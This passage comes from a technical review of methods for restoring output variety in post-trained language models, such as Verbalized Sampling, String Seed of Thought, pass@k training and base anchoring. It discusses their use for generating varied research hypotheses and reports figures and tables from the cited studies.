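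How much money and time a failed attempt takes matters more than either count. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. The model made progress on about one problem per 11 attempts, so if failures cost about as much, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each of those problems. A laboratory that had the same success rate and spent three months on each hypothesis would need more than two and a half years to get one result. Every hypothesis that repeated an earlier one would add three months.

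## Methods that restore variety

If a laboratory spends three months on every repeated hypothesis, even a modest gain in variety is useful, provided the ideas don't get worse. Some methods change only the prompt or the sampling, so anyone who can use a model can try them. Others change the training, which requires access to the model's weights and usually some way of scoring its answers.

### Temperature

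Raising the temperature helps up to a point. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) drew eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average number of distinct answers per request rose from 4.70 at a temperature of 0.6 to 5.57 at 1.0, and a usefulness score also rose.

Raising the temperature can do more harm than good. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent random people, and it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Adjusting the temperature did not solve the problem, because quality dropped sharply.

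Temperature acts on every token, so raising it randomizes the wording along with the idea. *Intent Factored Generation* separates the two by having the model write a few keywords or a summary at a high temperature, then the full answer at a lower one. For a hypothesis, the keywords might name a material and a mechanism, and the lower temperature would keep the explanation coherent.

### Verbalized Sampling

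Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose asking a model for several answers at once, together with the probability of each. A researcher would use the method like this:

1. Ask for five hypotheses sampled at random from the full range of possible answers, each with a probability.
2. To get less common ideas, ask only for hypotheses with a probability below some limit, such as 10%. In the tests, lower limits gave more variety.
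3. Repeat the request for more. Very long lists lower the quality, so several short ones work better.

The method rests on a theory about preference training. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, so their ratings reward typical answers as well as good ones. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for answer y as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where R_true is the answer's real quality, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives

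π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the starting model proposes a familiar hypothesis three times as often as an equally good but unusual one. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the ratio becomes 243 to 1. Among equally good answers, the effect is like sampling whole answers from the starting model at a temperature of 1/γ. Raising the temperature afterward does not simply undo that effect, because the software applies temperature to one token at a time, not to whole answers.

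To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model, and α came to 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Part of this preference could be reasonable, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may be more probable. Better reward models would not remove the bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it remains even when the reward is estimated perfectly, and collecting more preference data does not help.

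Asking a narrowed model for a distribution of answers is supposed to restore variety because the model still gives its most typical reply, and the most typical reply to such a request is a varied set. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text. Hypotheses that nobody has written down have no such frequencies, so a researcher should treat the stated probabilities as a way to get variety, not as the chance that a hypothesis is true.

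### Lists with and without probabilities

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, by embedding distance, as asking for one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | A plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
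| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which trains a system to pick the best model for each request, left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments for this reason. Four comparisons used simple questions with many valid answers. In three of them, asking for 100 answers with probabilities found up to 6 percentage points more of the valid answers than asking for a plain list. In the fourth, it found 6 points fewer. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* also found that plain lists were more varied than independent samples. Asking for probabilities takes little extra effort, but a researcher may get much of the benefit from asking for a list alone.

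Verbalized Sampling has also worked well for generating research ideas. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* reports that, on subsets of the keywords, using it at low reasoning effort produced at least as much variety as an ordinary prompt at high effort. It used 80–100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea, and judge models did not rate the ideas lower in quality. Some of this reduction may come from how the tokens are counted, since a chain of thought that precedes five ideas adds only a fifth of its tokens to the count for each idea.

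The same study found that changing the prompt and changing the reasoning effort produce measurably different sets of ideas. Combining the two might therefore add more variety than either alone.

### How much a prompt can recover

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that changes at inference time (when someone uses the model) cannot repair diversity collapse by themselves. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because the change they tested was removing the chain of thought. They did not ask the model for lists or probabilities.

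Zhang and colleagues tested those requests on Tulu 3, a family of 70-billion-parameter models with a saved copy from each stage of training. The base model's poems had a variety of 45.4%. When the researchers asked for one poem at a time, variety fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30% throughout. The prompt raised the DPO model's variety from about a quarter of the base model's to about two thirds.

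So post-training had made the other kinds of poem unlikely replies to a direct request, but had not erased them. Karouzos and colleagues are still right that the collapse is in the weights, since a third of the variety did not return and independent answers to the same direct request remain as alike as before. Some of the variety measured in the base model may also come from poor poems that are not worth recovering.

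These numbers are also evidence against typicality as the main cause of the lost variety. The theory is about preference training, but SFT removed 24.6 points of variety and DPO, the preference-training step, removed only another 10. The evidence that the prompt works seems stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it.

### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba have the model supply its own randomness by prompting it to write a random string and then use the string to choose an answer. A common way is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes for "k4Z" are 107, 52 and 90, which add up to 249. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, so a model with five hypotheses numbered 0 to 4 would develop the last one.

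The string does not have to be very random. Suppose a model choosing among five options picks each character independently but with a strong bias, so that the remainders are 0.3 away from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. Misaki and Akiba prove that, ignoring sampling noise, the final choice after n characters is at most (2 × 0.3)ⁿ away from even, which is 0.006 for ten characters.

On the 100 open-ended requests, the method raised the number of distinct answers out of eight from 4.70 to 6.19. Usefulness rose from 5.17 to 5.92, slightly below the 6.03 reached at a temperature of 1.0. Each answer is independent, so a user can draw thousands in parallel without showing the model its earlier ones. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often cannot do the arithmetic. Some models use only the first character, which reintroduces the bias.

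In most cases the model listed options and used the random string to pick one, which makes the choice fair but adds no new options. If all five hypotheses are variations on LLZO, the model will still pick one of those. On creative requests, the model more often built a template and filled each part at random, which can produce combinations it would not have listed.

### Different papers and different models

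Changing what the model reads can add ideas that repeated sampling does not. Wang and colleagues found that this still holds when models reason first. With reasoning on, ideas from a single set of papers were 17–25% less varied than ideas from the topic alone, but pooling several sets of papers added slightly more variety than it did without reasoning. *FlowPIE* (2026) automates the process by searching for more papers while developing an idea and evolving groups of ideas in isolation from one another. By its own measure, even its first batch of ideas was more varied than the output of two earlier systems.

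Mixing models is easy but has restored less variety, as the small gain in the experiment by Bisht and colleagues shows. The gain might be larger with models trained on very different data, but the leading models' training data includes much the same literature.

A base model could also propose ideas for a post-trained model to refine. This could combine the base model's variety with the post-trained model's reliability. It resembles the plan by Kees and Janus, except that a second model does the work they gave to a person. The refining step is the weak point, because the post-trained model may turn a rough idea into the proposal it would have written anyway. Measuring variety before and after refinement would show whether this happens, but none of the studies covered here did so for research ideas.

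A model trained only with reinforcement learning might be a useful compromise. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The correct answers from the model trained without SFT or DPO were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that model's accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the other model.

### Training for at least one success

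Ordinary RLVR rewards each answer separately. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, instead reward a group of k answers if at least one is correct. The objective is the average of

max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

where each R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In practice, the model writes N answers to a problem, of which c are correct, and a formula covers every possible group of k. The average group reward is the familiar estimate of pass@k:

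R̄ = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

The advantage of an answer determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. For a correct answer it is

A₊ = (1 − R̄) / √(R̄(1 − R̄))

and for a wrong one

A₋ = [1 − R̄ − C(N−c−1, k−1) / C(N−1, k−1)] / √(R̄(1 − R̄))

The table gives the advantage of each correct answer when N is 32.

| Correct answers out of 32 | Ordinary training (k = 1) | Pass@4 training |
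| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.57 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the advantages are smaller in pass@4 training, but a higher learning rate can offset that. The important difference is that they shrink faster down the column. A lone correct answer counts about 10 times as much as one of 24 correct answers in ordinary training, and 60 times as much in pass@4 training. When 24 of the 32 answers are already correct, almost every group of four contains a correct one, so more correct answers would add very little. The penalty for wrong answers shrinks too, which leaves the model freer to try other approaches.

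Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, and also tried ordinary training after pass@k training. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k.

| | Ordinary training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, puzzles | 12.9% / 21.3% | 17.9% / 29.8% | 30.8% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, puzzles | 45.2% / 56.0% | 44.5% / 57.4% | 46.8% / 57.9% |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, questions with images | 63.7% / 78.9% | 63.0% / 80.0% | 64.4% / 80.7% |

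The large gain for the 7B model is not typical. Much of it came from code-breaking puzzles, where the last stage raised pass@1 from 14% to 97%. The 32B model reached 96% on these with ordinary training alone, so pass@k training may mostly have helped the small model learn something a larger one can learn without it. For the other two models, pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 0.7 points and raised pass@k by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Ordinary training afterward raised pass@1 by more than it had fallen.

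This kind of training needs a verifier, which most research hypotheses lack. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tried it on math problems without an answer key, treating the model's most common answer as correct. Pass@k eventually fell. When the model's confidence was low, its most common answer was often wrong, and when its confidence was high, its solutions became more alike. Having the model check its own answers when its confidence was low gave much better results. For research ideas, however, treating the most common hypothesis as correct would reward the consensus that researchers want to escape.

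### Rewarding answers that are good and rare

Preference training can favor variety without a verifier if the pairs of answers are chosen differently. DPO usually trains a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. In Diverse Preference Optimization, Lanchantin and colleagues instead train the model to prefer the rarest of the high-scoring answers in a pool to the most common of the low-scoring ones. Suppose a model's five best electrolyte hypotheses are four variations on LLZO and one polymer. DPO would reinforce whichever scored highest, probably a variation on LLZO. Diverse Preference Optimization would reinforce the polymer, even if it scored slightly lower.

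This method produced up to 30% more variety than the starting model and 46% more than DPO on the task of inventing people, with no loss of quality according to a reward model. Its effect on pass@1 is unknown because the task has no correct answers. The paper also reports a 75% increase in "story diversity", but in that test the model wrote five keywords for each story title, not a story. The method also depends on the reward model scoring good unusual answers correctly, which is much harder for hypotheses than for names and keywords.

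*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds variety to the reward in reinforcement learning. On four sets of competition math problems, its method, DARLING, improved both pass@1 and pass@128 over ordinary training with GRPO. The gains were 3.5 and 7.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.9 and 10.2 points with a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Protecting rare solutions

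A simpler way to keep variety is to add an entropy bonus during training, but its size is hard to set. In experiments by Chen, Qin and colleagues, a large bonus could ruin training, while smaller ones did worse than pass@k training and sometimes lowered performance as training went on.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a model should keep its variety on only some problems. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct answer 92% of the time, so training rarely has anything to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and can wipe out the rare solution.

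Zhou's remedy is per-problem base anchoring. The frozen base model first tries each training problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, training on that problem proceeds as usual. If it never succeeds, the model being trained gets no reward for that problem, and a KL penalty keeps its answers close to the base model's. The extra attempts add only about 1% to the number of answers generated during training.

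Zhou tested this and several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B, using the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. The base model scored 10.2% on pass@1 and 69.1% on pass@256.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Stopping after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Leaving out the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |
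| Per-problem base anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points and raised pass@256 by 2.4 points, and the general KL penalty had similar effects. Anchoring improved both scores, and it outperformed GRPO in all three pairs of runs. Liu's theorem, under which a gain in pass@1 must worsen results on some problem, does not rule this out, because a real model can learn to treat different problems differently. Stopping early, which takes the least compute of the options in the table, recovered almost 2 points of pass@256 without lowering pass@1.

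These results need replication. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems overall, which seems inconsistent. Zhou's averages for ordinary GRPO after 1,000 steps also match, to the decimal, the changes that Yue and colleagues reported after 150 steps, even though they found much larger losses with longer training.

The advice also conflicts with earlier work. Zhou withholds reward training from problems that the base model fails in all eight attempts, while Chen, Zheng and colleagues raised pass@256 by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Both used models with about 7 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how best to treat such problems. Either way, anchoring can only preserve what the base model could already do.

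### Learning from how real papers came about

Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Liberates*, trained models specifically to develop research ideas. They started from published papers and the earlier papers each one cites. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, then wrote two kinds of research plan, each moving through stages such as gathering evidence, organizing it and forming a hypothesis:

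- For a **Hindsight** plan, the teacher saw summaries of the cited papers and of the published paper, and reconstructed a path from one to the other.
- For a **Foresight** plan, it saw only the cited papers and proposed a new direction.

The researchers fine-tuned eight smaller models, the students, on 50,000 plans, either Hindsight or Foresight. The students saw only the work cited by the published paper, not the paper itself. When each student wrote five plans from the same set of papers, the Hindsight students' plans were more varied by all four measures and for all eight models. This was surprising because Foresight leaves the teacher free to explore, which should make the plans more varied. A judge model also rated the Hindsight students' plans 2% higher overall and more novel.

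Mooney and colleagues attribute this to the source of the examples. Each Hindsight plan leads to a different real paper, so the training data contain the variety of thousands of researchers' choices. The Foresight plans all reflect one teacher's habits. This explanation fits how SFT works, since a student learns to be about as varied as its examples. It also fits the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, in which SFT could raise or lower variety toward a target.

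The result is promising because it concerns research plans, but part of the effect may have less interesting explanations. The Hindsight examples were almost 50% longer, and the one printed in the paper specifies datasets and model sizes early. Plans with more such details can differ in them and still share an idea. The smaller models' pretraining data may also have included the published papers. If so, Hindsight training could have taught the models to recall real papers, which a judge would easily mistake for novelty.

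Mooney and colleagues also gave the plans to a coding agent, which wrote a program and a short paper from each. Another judge model rated the results of Hindsight plans highest on whether the code ran, how well the work drew on earlier research, and how useful it was. The test covered only five sets of cited papers and did not measure whether any project made a discovery.

### Varied text and varied science

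Most of these methods target differences in wording or embeddings, which can increase without changing a model's deeper patterns. The workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two deeper features of stories, their openings and their emotional arcs. Both still collapsed after training designed to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis suggests that the preference data slightly favor certain patterns and that training amplifies this preference.

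As with added reasoning, a method could increase the embedding distance between research proposals by making a model connect more pairs of fields, while every proposal was still motivated by bridging two lines of work. This could explain the gains from Verbalized Sampling on research ideas, and whether it does is the main question for future work in the study that measured them.

A stricter test would compare what the hypotheses predict. If two proposals call for the same experiment and expect the same result, a laboratory gains nothing by having both, even if their wording differs. Specialists could sort a few hundred ideas this way, some generated with a method for increasing variety and some without.

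Even a real increase in the variety of ideas might not improve research. The table shows what researchers have tested each method on.

| Method | Tested on | Research result measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbalized Sampling | Creative writing, simple questions, research ideas | None |
| String Seed of Thought | Games of chance, open-ended requests, research ideas | None |
| Pass@k training, DARLING, base anchoring | Math and puzzles | None |
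| Diverse Preference Optimization | Invented people, story keywords | None |
| Hindsight training | Research plans | Judge's ratings of code and short papers |
| Different starting directions for agents | Weak-to-strong supervision | Performance of the trained model |
| Novelty filter | Sycophancy and power seeking | Safety of the trained model |
| Evolutionary search | Programs and mathematical constructions | Score of the best solution |

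Among the prompting methods, Verbalized Sampling has come closest to a practical benefit. Zhang and colleagues used it to write 1,000 math problems and trained small models on them. The models solved 36.1% of the problems in three math tests, compared with 34.3% after training on problems from a plain list and 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time. Variety in the text improved scores that could be checked against an answer key, but it may not help a single research project the way it helps training data.

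The methods that have produced research results do more than add variety, so those results don't isolate its effect. Giving agents different starting directions also gives them human advice, and evolutionary search also accumulates improvements. The cleanest test of changing variety through the prompt on a research-like task is still the one on Kaggle competitions, where agents won fewer medals when told to produce similar ideas. Those agents could try again after a failure. A laboratory that can run only three experiments may gain even more from a varied list of hypotheses, but nobody has yet compared what such a laboratory finds with and without one.
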